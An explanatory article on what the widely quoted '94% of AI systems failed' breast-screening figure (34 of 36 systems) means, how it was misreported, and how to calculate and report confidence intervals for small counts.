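# Percentages from Small Numbers of AI Systems in Medical Studies: What "94% of Systems Failed" Means and How to Report Such Counts

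## Where does the claim that 94% of AI systems failed come from?

Medical researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) often test several systems against a human expert and report what share did worse. A few dozen systems is a large number for such a study, but readers often see the result as a percentage.

The best-known case comes from breast cancer screening. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) found that 34 of 36 AI systems (94%) were less accurate than a single radiologist at reading mammograms, the X-ray images used in screening. "94% of AI systems failed" is a shortened version of that finding, and the percentage is based on only 36 systems. All of them had been tested by 2021, and Freeman, Geppert and colleagues warned that AI systems are short-lived and that published assessments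 may already be out of date. The evidence has grown rapidly since then, as *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025) notes, so the figure doesn't show how well AI reads mammograms now.

The 94% comes from a count of 34 out of 36 AI systems. The numerator, 34, is the number of systems that did worse than a radiologist, and the denominator, 36, is the total number of systems.

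### The review and its two counts

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the National Health Service on screening, commissioned the review from a University of Warwick team led by Sian Taylor-Phillips. The committee explained in *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021) that its AI task group wanted to know whether an AI system could replace a human reader of mammograms.

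Freeman, Geppert and colleagues' *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* (2022), the team's longer report for the committee, describes the programme that such a system would join. Two people read each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, arbitration settles it. In 2018–19 the English programme screened 1.82 million women and found breast cancer in 15,285, fewer than one in a hundred. Screening programmes miss between 15% and 35% of the cancers present. An AI system might miss fewer because it doesn't tire, but flagging too many healthy women would cause needless anxiety and fill clinics with extra appointments.

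Freeman and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2010 and May 2021, found 4,016 records, read 464 papers in full and kept 12 studies, covering 131,822 women. An AI system tends to perform better on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, so they accepted only tests on images from other centres. Five of the 12 studies tested AI as a replacement for a radiologist, four as a filter to set aside low-risk mammograms, and three as an aid to a radiologist. None had followed AI in use in a real screening programme. The studies were too few and too different to combine statistically, so the team described them one by one, and the 94% is a simple count rather than an estimate from a statistical model.

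The claim comes from three studies that ran AI systems on old mammograms and compared the output with the original radiologist's decisions. The studies covered 79,910 women, of whom 1,878 had cancer found at screening or within the following 12 months. Thirty-four of the 36 systems (94%) were less accurate than one radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. The second result is less famous, but it is the comparison with current practice in countries where two people read every mammogram.

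The same abstract also reports that in five small studies, all five AI systems were more accurate than a single radiologist. "100% of AI systems beat the radiologist" would have been as arithmetically correct as the 94%. The authors had good reasons to trust these studies less. Of the 1,086 women included, 520 (48%) had cancer, compared with less than 1% in real screening. The radiologists were reading in a laboratory, where people read differently from the way they do in the clinic. In three of the five studies, the AI only assisted a radiologist and never worked alone. Adding the two counts together would give a failure rate of 34 of 41, or 83%, but this would mix quite different kinds of test. The 94% therefore depends on a reasonable decision about which studies belong in the denominator, and readers can't see that decision from the percentage alone.

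### How the wording changed

Freeman and colleagues stated their main result in three ways in the same paper. In the abstract, they wrote "Thirty four (94%) of 36 AI systems". The summary box headed "What this study adds" omits the total of 36 and gives only "94% of AI systems". The discussion gives 34 of 36 without a percentage and attributes the result to two studies with 76,813 women, whereas the abstract attributes it to three studies with 79,910 women. The difference of 3,097 women is exactly the number in the one American study among the three.

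The journal's press release, posted on the University of Warwick's site as *Insufficient evidence that AI breast cancer screening is accurate enough*, gave "34 out of 36 or 94%" and reported the five laboratory studies alongside it. Reuters included all of this. The radiology news site AuntMinnie printed the count without the percentage in *Review claims to find flaws in studies on AI for breast cancer*. The American cardiologist Eric Topol called the review "very disappointing" in a tweet, but he quoted the authors' sentence with both numbers. LinksMedicus' *Systematic review finds there is insufficient evidence* (2021) reproduces the tweet.

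Other coverage separated the 94% from its denominator of 36 systems. pharmaphorum's *AI breast cancer screening 'not accurate enough to replace humans'* mentioned three large studies and almost 80,000 subjects, then reported that "the majority (94%)" were less accurate than a single radiologist. A reader could only take this as 94% of the studies or of the subjects, and both readings are wrong. Tech Brew's newsletter item *Study* gave the 94% without the denominator in its subheading, but included the 36 further down.

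Two trade sites, Hospital Healthcare and Hospital Pharmacy Europe, published nearly identical reports that gave the figure as 96%. No count out of 36 systems gives that percentage, since 34 of 36 is 94.4% and 35 of 36 is 97.2%. Neither report included the total of 36, which would have let readers catch the error.

Researchers have misreported the result too. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) cited the review for the claim that AI was less precise than one radiologist "in 94% of case". This makes a share of systems look like a share of patients, which is far more alarming because it suggests that AI does worse on nearly every mammogram. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023) stated that "only 5 of 36" systems did better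 than a single reader. By the review's figure, only two did. The five may have come from the laboratory studies.

The UK National Screening Committee, which paid for the work, avoided the problem by not using a percentage. It wrote, "A few achieved similar accuracy to one reader under study conditions", and said that none matched two expert readers. This wording is less precise than "34 of 36", but it is hard to misread.

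The review's phrase was "less accurate". Tech Brew came closest to "failed", saying that algorithms "fall short in a big way" and that AI is "far from fail-proof". "Failed" implies a pass mark, but the review's phrase only compares one performance with another. Two commercial systems in the review caught 67% of cancers, compared with 77% for the first radiologist. Readers can judge from those figures how serious the shortfall is. The tally of 34 doesn't show the size of these gaps, and would have included a system that trailed by only one percentage point.

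### What "less accurate" means for a screening test

A screening test can miss people who have the disease or flag people who don't, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A test that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity but would be useless, because its specificity would be zero.

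Most of these AI systems give each mammogram a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, for instance, the AI system scored each examination from 0 to 100, and the researchers used a threshold of 40 because an earlier study had matched that value to the specificity of an average radiologist. A careless choice can make a good system unusable. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives the example of recalling every woman whose mammogram gets the top score of 10, which would bring back about 10% of all women, two to four times the normal rate in Norway.

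Moving the threshold raises sensitivity at the expense of specificity, or the reverse. One German study in the Freeman review shows this with one system and one set of 17,895 examinations, each scored from 1 to 10. The study measured sensitivity only for cancers that radiologists had already found.

| The system flags scores above | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 15% |
| 5 | 96% | 45% |
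| 7 | 92% | 66% |

No single row gives the system's overall accuracy, so researchers commonly judge whether a system is less accurate than a radiologist by holding one measure equal and comparing the other. The best example in the review is the winner of the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, an open competition in 2016 and 2017 that supplied most of the 36 systems. When its threshold was set to catch 77.1% of cancers, the same share as the first radiologist caught, the system had a specificity of 88%, compared with 96.7% for the radiologist.

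A loss of nine percentage points in specificity means many needless recalls in screening, because most of the women screened are healthy. Among 10,000 women, of whom 70 have cancer, the radiologist and the AI system would each find 54 of the 70. The radiologist would also recall about 330 healthy women, and the AI system about 1,190.

### Proportions, chance and confidence intervals

A percentage is the numerator divided by the denominator, multiplied by 100, so it doesn't show how large the denominator was. For example, 17 of 18 and 940 of 1,000 are both 94%.

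The difference between those two matters because of sampling variation, the tendency of samples from the same source to differ by chance. Suppose exactly 90% of the AI systems in an enormous pool were less accurate than a radiologist. A researcher who drew 36 systems at random would expect 32 or 33 less accurate ones, but about three draws in ten would contain 34 or more. A result of 34 of 36 could thus easily come from a pool in which the true share was 90%. With 1,000 systems in each draw, the percentages would usually be much closer to 90%.

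A confidence interval puts a range around a result to allow for chance variation between samples. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, which is not the same as a 95% chance that one particular range is right. For example, Waugh and colleagues tested an AI system that gave its highest risk score to 63 of the 67 cancers that radiologists had found. Its sensitivity was also 94%, and they reported a 95% confidence interval of 85.4% to 98.4%. So even with 67 cancers, the data are compatible with a true sensitivity of either 86% or 98%.

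The abstract of the 2021 review gives no such interval for its 94%. The review does report intervals for the sensitivity and specificity of several individual systems, and some are very narrow because they are based on thousands of women. Those intervals express uncertainty about how one system performs across women, whom Freeman and colleagues named as their unit of analysis. The 94%, however, is a share of only 36 systems. The 79,910 women in the three studies make each comparison with a radiologist more precise, but they do not increase the number of systems.

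### The questions that the figure raises

The precision of the 94% depends on how much chance alone could have changed the count of 34 of 36, and on whether the 36 systems are separate pieces of evidence, since most of them came from a single competition.

The count also depends on the failure criterion, the rule a study uses to class a system as worse than its comparator. A different threshold, a different radiologist or a required margin could change whether a system counts as a failure, and confidence intervals don't account for that.

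The 36 systems had either entered a competition or been chosen by a research team for testing, and their results had been published by May 2021. They were not drawn at random from a pool, as the imaginary researcher's systems were in the example above, so the percentage may not apply to other systems. A competition with a thousand entries would have produced a far more precise percentage, but it would still have described only competition entries.

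## How uncertain is a figure of 34 out of 36?

Doctors were already arguing about percentages from small groups in the 1830s. In 1835 the Paris physician Pierre Louis published counts of patients to show that bloodletting did little good in pneumonia. Supporters of this "numerical method", as they called it, wanted figures in place of words such as "often" and "rarely", while opponents preferred to trust a doctor's experience with the individual patient. Jules Gavarret, a young physician who had studied under the mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson, attended the debates, according to the James Lind Library, a website on the history of treatment tests. He agreed with Louis that doctors should count, but in an 1840 book he complained that Louis had gone no further than the percentage.

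Lejeune, Lanier and Trotoux, in *Statistique inférentielle au fil de l'ouvrage de Jules Gavarret*, reproduce Gavarret's calculation for typhoid fever. Of the 140 patients Louis had described, 52 died (37%). Gavarret calculated the possible error as 2√(2 × deaths × survivors ÷ patients³), which comes to 0.1155 for 52 deaths and 88 survivors. He concluded that Louis had shown only that between about 26 and 49 patients in 100 would die under the same treatment. The arithmetic is correct, but the limits are wider than a modern 95% confidence interval because Gavarret followed Poisson in using a probability of 0.9953, or odds of 212 to 1. The 95% interval for the same patients is 29% to 45%.

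Gavarret wrote that a conclusion from few observations "merits no degree of confidence in any case whatsoever", in the translation on the James Lind Library's *Gavarret LDJ (1840)*. He wanted several hundred patients, and his printed table of errors began at 300. Lejeune and colleagues consider this too strict, since statisticians can now draw conclusions from small samples. But Gavarret's formula doesn't work for small samples. For 34 of 36, it gives a range of 84% to 105%, and no share can exceed 100%.

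To explain his reasoning, Gavarret imagined drawing balls at random from an urn to estimate the share of white balls inside. The calculations below similarly treat the 36 AI systems as independent draws from one very large population, and estimate the share of that population that is less accurate than a single radiologist. This assumption is doubtful, since most of the 36 came from one competition, but it lets us calculate how much chance alone could have moved the figure.

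### Five ways to calculate the interval

In the formulas, x is the numerator, n is the denominator, p is the observed share x/n, and z is 1.96, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) describes all five methods.

Most textbooks teach the Wald interval:

p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n)

If researchers drew many samples of n systems, the observed shares would form roughly a bell curve around the true share. The square root estimates the standard deviation of that curve, known as the standard error. Its correct value depends on the true share, which is unknown, so the Wald method uses the observed share instead. For 34 of 36, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, and the interval is 94.4% plus or minus 7.5 points, or 87.0% to 101.9%. The upper limit is impossible. It exceeds 100%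 because the method extends the interval equally in both directions, and 94.4% is only 5.6 points below 100%. With 5 of 5, 1 − p is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though a sample of five leaves the true share uncertain. Gavarret's formula is the same, with 2.83 in place of 1.96.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids putting the observed share in the place of the true one. The statistician goes through every possible true share, works out the standard error that it would produce, and keeps it if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Take a true share of 82%. With 36 systems its standard error is 6.4 points, so 94.4% is 1.94 standard errors away and 82% stays in. A true share of 81% is 2.06 standard errors away, so it drops out. Solving the equation for the two end points gives:

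(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

The centre of this interval is 90.2%, below the observed 94.4%, because the formula shifts the centre towards 50%. The shift is larger when n is small.

Alan Agresti and Brent Coull wanted something simpler to teach. Their interval keeps Wilson's centre and then applies the Wald formula to it:

p′ ± z√(p′(1 − p′)/n′), where n′ = n + z² and p′ = (x + z²/2)/n′

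Since z² is close to 4, this amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data, so treating 34 of 36 as 36 of 40 gives almost the same answer. The interval can still extend above 100%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution instead of the bell curve. Statisticians often call the interval "exact" because the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of each possible count for a given true share. The lower limit is the true share at which a count of 34 or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit is the true share at which a count of 34 or fewer would have that probability. Finding these limits usually takes software, but the lower limit for 5 of 5 is easy to calculate by hand. If the true share is s, the chance that all five systems meet the criterion is s⁵, which equals 0.025 when s is 0.478.

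The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a probability distribution for the true share (the prior) and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), which belongs to a family of distributions over values from 0 to 1. After x successes in n draws, the updated distribution is Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), which for 34 of 36 is Beta(34.5, 2.5). The interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end of this distribution. When every draw is a success, the upper limit is set at 100%.

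| Method | 34 of 36 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 87% to 102% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 82% to 98% | 57% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 81% to 99% | 51% to 105% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 81% to 99% | 48% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 83% to 99% | 62% to 100% |

All the methods except Wald give similar intervals for 34 of 36. The true share could be anywhere from a little over 80% to almost 100%. Most systems in the population would be less accurate than a radiologist in either case, so the review's main conclusion holds. The share of exceptions is much less certain. It was one system in 18 in the sample, but if the true share of less accurate systems is 82%, nearly one system in five would be at least as accurate as the radiologist.

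In the small laboratory studies, 5 of 5 systems were more accurate than a single radiologist. The choice of method matters for this count, because Wilson's method puts the true share of such systems that would beat the radiologist above half, while by Clopper–Pearson it could be just under half.

### Counts of zero and the rule of three

When a study finds no exceptions in n draws, the upper 95% limit for the true share of exceptions is roughly 3/n, by the rule of three. If the true share is q, the chance of seeing no exceptions is (1 − q)ⁿ. The limit is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%, which is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q when q is small.

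The review also found that all 36 systems were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together, so the rule applies here too. It gives an upper limit of 3/36, or 8.3%, and the exact calculation gives 8.0%. Even after 36 failures out of 36, the true share of systems that match a group of radiologists could be as high as about one in twelve.

The shortcut is inaccurate when n is very small, because q is no longer small. For zero exceptions in five, it gives 60%, while the exact calculation gives 45%. For zero in two, it gives 150%. The shortcut is still cautious, because it always gives a higher figure than the exact calculation.

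The rule also differs from the two-sided intervals in the table because it puts all of the 5% at one end instead of 2.5% at each. *Confidence intervals can be helpful* (Campbell, 1994) gives an example from a trial of the drug interleukin 2 for head and neck cancer, in which 4 of 16 patients responded to a low dose and none of 15 to a high dose. The investigators concluded that the low dose worked and the high dose didn't. Campbell's two-sided interval for 0 of 15 runs from 0% to 22%, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 20%. The interval for 4 of 16 runs from 7% to 53%. Campbell's two intervals overlap widely, and a significance test found no clear difference between the doses (P = 0.1). The zero didn't prove that the high dose was ineffective, because the data were compatible with a response rate of one patient in five.

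### What one changed verdict does

In a study of n systems, each system accounts for 100/n percentage points. The table shows how much the percentage changes when a study reclassifies one system, for instance after correcting a data error. Both 34 of 36 and the hypothetical count of 472 of 500 round to 94.4%.

| Count | Percentage | After one changed verdict | Wilson interval before | Wilson interval after |
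|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 80% | 57% to 100% | 38% to 96% |
| 34 of 36 | 94.4% | 91.7% | 82% to 98% | 78% to 97% |
| 472 of 500 | 94.4% | 94.2% | 92% to 96% | 92% to 96% |

If five systems all succeed, changing one verdict lowers the success rate from 100% to 80%. With 500 systems, changing one verdict makes no visible difference to the interval. With 36, one verdict in either direction would have changed "94%" to "92%" or "97%", and no other result between 92% and 97% is possible. The decimal in "94.4%" therefore comes from the division and doesn't mean that the figure is precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

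### How often each interval contains the true share

Some methods for calculating a 95% confidence interval do not achieve 95% coverage, which is the percentage of samples in which the interval contains the true value. For 36 independent systems, coverage can be calculated from the binomial distribution. If the true share is 90%, the Wald interval has a coverage of only 88%, while the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both have 95.4%. If the true share is 95%, coverage is 84% for Wald, 96.8% for Wilson and 99.2% for Clopper–Pearson.

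The Wald interval performs poorly here when a sample contains very few exceptions. If the true share is 90%, about 11% of samples of 36 contain one exception or none. A count of 35 out of 36 gives a Wald interval that starts at 92%, and a count of 36 out of 36 gives an interval with zero width. Both intervals miss the true value and look more precise than the intervals that contain it.

Brown and colleagues showed that the coverage of the 95% Wald interval doesn't improve steadily as the sample grows, although many textbooks present poor coverage as a small-sample problem. With a true share of 50%, coverage is 95.1% for a sample of 17 but 91.9% for a sample of 40. With a sample of 100, coverage is 95.2% when the true share is 10.6% but 91.1% when it is 10.7%.

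Their most extreme example has a true share of 0.5%. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at a sample size of 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because counts come only in whole numbers. At 591, a sample with a single event gives an interval whose upper limit is just above 0.5%. At 592, that limit falls just below 0.5%, so the interval misses the true share in every sample with a single event, which is about 15% of samples. Coverage jumps to some extent with every interval for a proportion, but with the Wald interval it jumps more and is usually below 95%.

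Textbooks give rules of thumb for when the standard interval can be used, such as requiring at least five or ten successes and as many failures. Brown and colleagues found that such rules don't guarantee good coverage. The review's count doesn't meet even the most lenient of them, because it includes only two exceptions.

Researchers who test language models have the same problem. They often calculate error bars from the central limit theorem, which justifies using a bell curve to approximate the error in an average. For a share of correct answers, this gives the Wald interval. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show such error bars for a test of 20 questions, where some extended past 100% and others had zero width. They also simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained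 the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well at every size.

That shortfall of 2.5 points is an average across the simulation, which drew true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%. The Wald interval performs worst near the two ends of that range, so the shortfall is probably larger for a count such as 34 of 36, which is about 94%.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence intervals across 456 benchmark instances, each consisting of one trained model applied to one task. Half of the tasks were classifying images and half were outlining structures in them. For each instance, the researchers built a realistic distribution from real results, drew thousands of artificial samples from it, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true performance. The formulas for proportions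 apply only to accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly. For accuracy, the Wilson interval performed best in very small samples, with typical coverage close to 95% at 10 images. The Wald interval performed poorly, and the Clopper–Pearson interval covered the true value more often than necessary.

This agrees with the earlier work, but real data could hardly have contradicted the theory on this point, because a count of correct answers from independent images follows the binomial distribution whatever the images are. The study's results on interval width are more informative. At 10 images the typical interval for classification was about 50 percentage points wide, and researchers typically needed about 250 images to narrow it to 10 points. The Wilson interval for 34 of 36 is 17 points wide despite its good coverage, because the sample is small, and a better formula wouldn't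 make it much narrower.

### Exact intervals or approximate ones?

Statisticians agree that the Wald interval is a poor choice for small counts but disagree about what should replace it. The comments printed with the article by Brown and colleagues include both sides.

George Casella argued for exact intervals by saying that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is. The Wilson interval's coverage can fall below 95%, and it falls furthest when the true share is very close to 0% or 100%. With 36 systems and a true share just above 99.5%, the Wilson interval misses the true share if there is even one exception, so its coverage is only about 84%. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta added that if a method can't match its stated coverage exactly, it should exceed it. Computers have also removed the old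 objection that exact intervals are hard to calculate. Newer exact methods also guarantee at least 95% coverage, with shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson.

Brown and colleagues replied that modern statisticians use "95%" to mean "about 95%". Most statistical models only approximate reality, so a guarantee within the model can't be a guarantee about the world. The guarantee also requires wider intervals, and even the newer exact intervals could be 8% to 10% longer on average than the Jeffreys or Wilson ones. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommended Wilson or Jeffreys. For larger samples they preferred Agresti–Coull for its simplicity, although Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that it was always the longest of the alternatives they compared. Agresti and Coull said that they would use the Wilson interval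 in practice and keep their own for teaching.

Bowyer and colleagues also favour Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and add that Bayesian intervals are easier to extend to clustered observations.

For the 94%, the case for exactness is less convincing than the reply to it. The Clopper–Pearson interval is guaranteed at least 95% coverage only if the systems are independent draws from one population. If they aren't, its coverage could be well below 95%, and calling it "exact" would be misleading. The Wilson interval has the same weakness but is presented only as approximate. For 34 of 36, the two intervals differ by only about one percentage point at each end.

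The approximate methods disagree most when every system gives the same result. For 5 of 5, the lower limit is 57% by Wilson's method, 62% by the plain Jeffreys method and 48% by the exact Clopper–Pearson method. Brown and colleagues found that the plain Jeffreys interval contains the true percentage too rarely when that percentage is near 0% or 100%. Their correction for counts with no exceptions lowers the limit for 5 of 5 to 48%, the same as Clopper–Pearson. A cautious author would use the Clopper–Pearson limit for such counts.

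### What a 95% interval does not mean

André and colleagues describe coverage as a property of a series of intervals, not of a single one. If 100 teams each drew 36 systems from the same population, about 95 of their Wilson intervals would contain the true share, but nobody could tell from one team's result whether its interval was among them. An interval of 82% to 98% therefore does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true share lies in that range.

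Gavarret made a related mistake when he wrote that the "therapeutic law" oscillates between its limits, as though the true mortality varied. Lejeune and colleagues point out that the true value is fixed and the interval varies from sample to sample.

A Bayesian credible interval gives a probability for the true share, but it requires a prior. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats every true share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, a result of 34 out of 36 gives a 95% credible interval of 82% to 98%, which matches the Wilson interval to the nearest percentage point, and a 73% chance that the true share is above 90%. An analyst with good reason to expect fewer failures would start from a different prior and get a lower figure, and with only 36 systems the difference can be noticeable.

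The range of 82% to 98% describes the share of systems, not the share of cancers they find. It is too narrow as a forecast for another batch of 36 systems, because a new batch would have chance variation of its own.

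## Which systems were counted, and what made each one a failure?

The main article by Freeman and colleagues doesn't list the 36 AI systems, but its text and tables contain enough detail to reconstruct the total. Thirty-two appear to come from the DREAM challenge, including 31 entries from competing teams and one ensemble that combined the scores of the eight best entries. Salim and colleagues (2020) tested three commercial systems on Swedish mammograms, and McKinney and colleagues (2020) tested one system from Google Health on American mammograms.

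| Source of the systems | Systems | Less accurate than one radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM challenge, individual entries | 31 | 31 |
| DREAM challenge, ensemble | 1 | 1 |
| Salim and colleagues | 3 | 2 |
| McKinney and colleagues | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 34 |

The totals match the published count, but this is a reconstruction and needs checking against the review's supplementary appendices before anyone relies on it. If it is right, 32 of the 34 failures came from the competition, and two of the other four systems (50%) were less accurate than a radiologist.

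The review's discussion, unlike its abstract, attributes all 36 systems to the two Swedish studies. It groups the Google study with the five laboratory studies, as one of six small studies in which AI beat a single radiologist. Without Google's successful system, the count for the two Swedish studies should be 34 of 35 (97%), but the discussion still gives 34 of 36.

### What happened in the DREAM challenge

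*Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition. More than 1,100 people took part, in 126 teams from 44 countries. The mammograms came from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American healthcare provider, and from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. To protect the women's privacy, the organisers didn't let the teams download or view the images. Each team submitted its software, and the organisers ran it behind a firewall. The software had to score each examination for the likelihood of a breast cancer diagnosis within 12 months.

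The organisers randomly assigned half of the American data to training, 20% to a public leaderboard on which each team could have up to nine attempts scored, and 30% to the final test. The final test covered 25,657 women, 283 of whom had cancer. Thirty-one teams submitted an entry for it.

The organisers ranked the entries by the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a system separates people with a disease from people without it across all operating thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy women flagged at each threshold. The AUC is also the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

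The median AUC of the 31 entries was 0.611, and the best was 0.855. About a quarter of the entries scored 0.54 or less, barely better than chance. One reason may be that the organisers' labels showed whether a woman had cancer but not where it was in the image. Schaffter and colleagues found that leading teams that had outside images with the tumours marked did significantly better than teams without them.

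So the 31 failures are a very mixed group, including some that nobody would have considered for a clinic. The winner, from the French company Therapixel, was a serious system, but it also fell well short of the radiologists on the American images. At the radiologists' sensitivity of 85.9%, the best entry had a specificity of 68.5%, compared with 90.5% for the radiologists. Giving the systems each woman's earlier mammograms and clinical details made almost no difference.

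### Were there 31 systems on the Swedish images, or 20?

The organisers ran only the top 20 entries on the Swedish images, which covered 68,008 women. Freeman and colleagues say that all 31 competed on the Swedish data. They also say that the ensemble lost to the radiologist even on the dataset used to choose its eight members, but Schaffter and colleagues chose those eight from the American results. Both statements probably come from the same misreading of a complicated competition.

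The difference affects which systems were eligible, because the review accepted only tests on images from centres that hadn't supplied the training data. The American final test didn't meet that condition for any team that trained its system on the organisers' images, and 11 of the 31 entries had no other test. A strict reading of the rule would leave 20 of those entries and change the count to 23 of 25, or 92%.

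The other 11 systems are very unlikely to have beaten a Swedish radiologist, though. They had ranked lowest on the American images, and the ranking of the top 20 was almost the same in both countries, with a correlation of 0.98.

The percentage depends much more on how many competition entries belong in the count. Every entry failed, so a count with k entries has k + 3 failures among k + 5 systems. The five other systems are the ensemble, three commercial systems and Google's, and of these the ensemble and two of the commercial systems failed.

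| Competition entries included | Less accurate than one radiologist | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no ensemble | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| The winner only | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| The 20 tested on Swedish images | 23 of 25 | 92% |
| The 31 in the final test | 34 of 36 | 94% |
| All 126 teams, if each had submitted a losing entry | 129 of 131 | 98% |

The last row is imaginary, but it shows that the headline percentage partly reflects how many teams finished the competition. An open contest will attract many weak entries, and each of them raises the failure rate without changing what the best systems can do. The weak entries are of very little use to the screening committee in judging whether AI could replace a human reader, because no hospital would choose them.

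Counting only the winner also has a drawback. The organisers identified it by its results, so it isn't a typical entry, and "4 of 6" wouldn't show how hard it was to build a good system at the time. The full count gives some indication of that, but it describes the field of developers, and most people who read "94% of AI systems" will think it describes the products on offer.

### How the studies matched each system to a radiologist

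The three studies chose their systems' thresholds in different ways.

Schaffter and colleagues set the systems' sensitivity to match the radiologists' and then compared specificity. On the Swedish images, specificity was 88% for the winning entry, 92.5% for the ensemble, and 96.7% for the first radiologist.

Salim and colleagues did the reverse, setting the thresholds to match the first radiologist's specificity and comparing sensitivity. Their sample contained 8,805 women, about 739 of whom had cancer. That share is far higher than in normal screening because they included every woman with cancer and only a random sample of the others. They didn't name the companies, so the systems are known only as AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3.

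| Reader | Cancers found | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | 605 | 81.9% | 96.6% |
| AI-2 | 495 | 67.0% | 96.6% |
| AI-3 | 498 | 67.4% | 96.7% |
| First radiologist | 572 | 77.4% | 96.6% |
| Second radiologist | 592 | 80.1% | 97.2% |
| Radiologists' consensus | 628 | 85.0% | 98.5% |

McKinney and colleagues used a separate set of images to find a threshold at which Google's system should beat the radiologist on both sensitivity and specificity, then tested the system on 3,097 women from one American centre. Its sensitivity was 56.2%, compared with 48.1% for the radiologist, and its specificity was 84.3%, compared with 80.8%.

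A DREAM entry could therefore fail only by flagging too many healthy women, while a commercial system in Salim's study could fail only by missing too many cancers. The difference would matter to a hospital, but the count of 34 includes both kinds of failure as "less accurate".

Holding one measure equal always gives a clear answer. Without that step, a system can be better on one measure and worse on the other. The review's methods section has no rule for such cases, and Freeman and colleagues seem to have decided them individually. In one of the five laboratory studies, radiologists had a sensitivity 11 percentage points higher with an AI aid than without it, but a specificity 0.9 points lower. The abstract includes that system among the five that were "more accurate". The discussion mentions an unpublished study of 275,900 women in which an AI system had higher sensitivity but lower specificity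 than the first radiologist, and was less accurate than a consensus of radiologists. Freeman and colleagues call that result "in line with" the 34 of 36. Each decision is defensible, since an 11-point gain can easily outweigh a 0.9-point loss, but another team could have classed the same results differently.

Schaffter and Salim could match their thresholds to the radiologists only because they already knew how the radiologists had done on the test images. In their longer report for the screening committee, Freeman and colleagues counted this as a source of bias, because a clinic has to choose its threshold before the results come in. Choosing it in advance can be hard. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, describes a trial installation of a later version of Google's system at 12 National Health Service sites,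 where it didn't affect patients' care. The images there differed enough from earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

This kind of hindsight usually helps the AI system, because it removes the risk of a badly chosen threshold. It therefore makes the DREAM failures more convincing and AI-1's success in the Swedish study a little less convincing.

### The choice of radiologist

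AI-1 counts as one of the two successes because it found 33 more cancers than the first radiologist at the same specificity. If there were no true difference in sensitivity, a gap at least this large would arise only about 3% of the time (P = 0.03). AI-1 found only 13 more cancers than the second radiologist (P = 0.40), who cleared slightly more of the healthy women. This result is best described as a tie, but a count of "more accurate" and "less accurate" systems has no category for ties.

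The phrase "a single radiologist" doesn't specify which one the researchers used. In Swedish programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the two weren't equally good in this sample. The review's summary box refers to "the original radiologist", which is slightly more specific but could still mean either one.

The American radiologists in McKinney's study were easier to outperform. Freeman and colleagues point out that their accuracy was below normal for American and European practice, and that either the mix of cases or the radiologists' skill could explain this. Longer follow-up probably contributed too. McKinney and colleagues counted any cancer diagnosed within 27 months of the mammogram, while the Swedish studies stopped at 12 months. A longer period includes more cancers that were too small to see, or didn't exist yet, at the time of the mammogram. In the recent British study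 of Google's system, which followed women for 39 months, the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7%.

Long follow-up lowers the AI system's sensitivity too, so it doesn't make the comparison within a study unfair. But it means Google's 56% can't be compared with a Swedish radiologist's 77%. We don't know whether Google's system would have passed the test that the DREAM entries failed.

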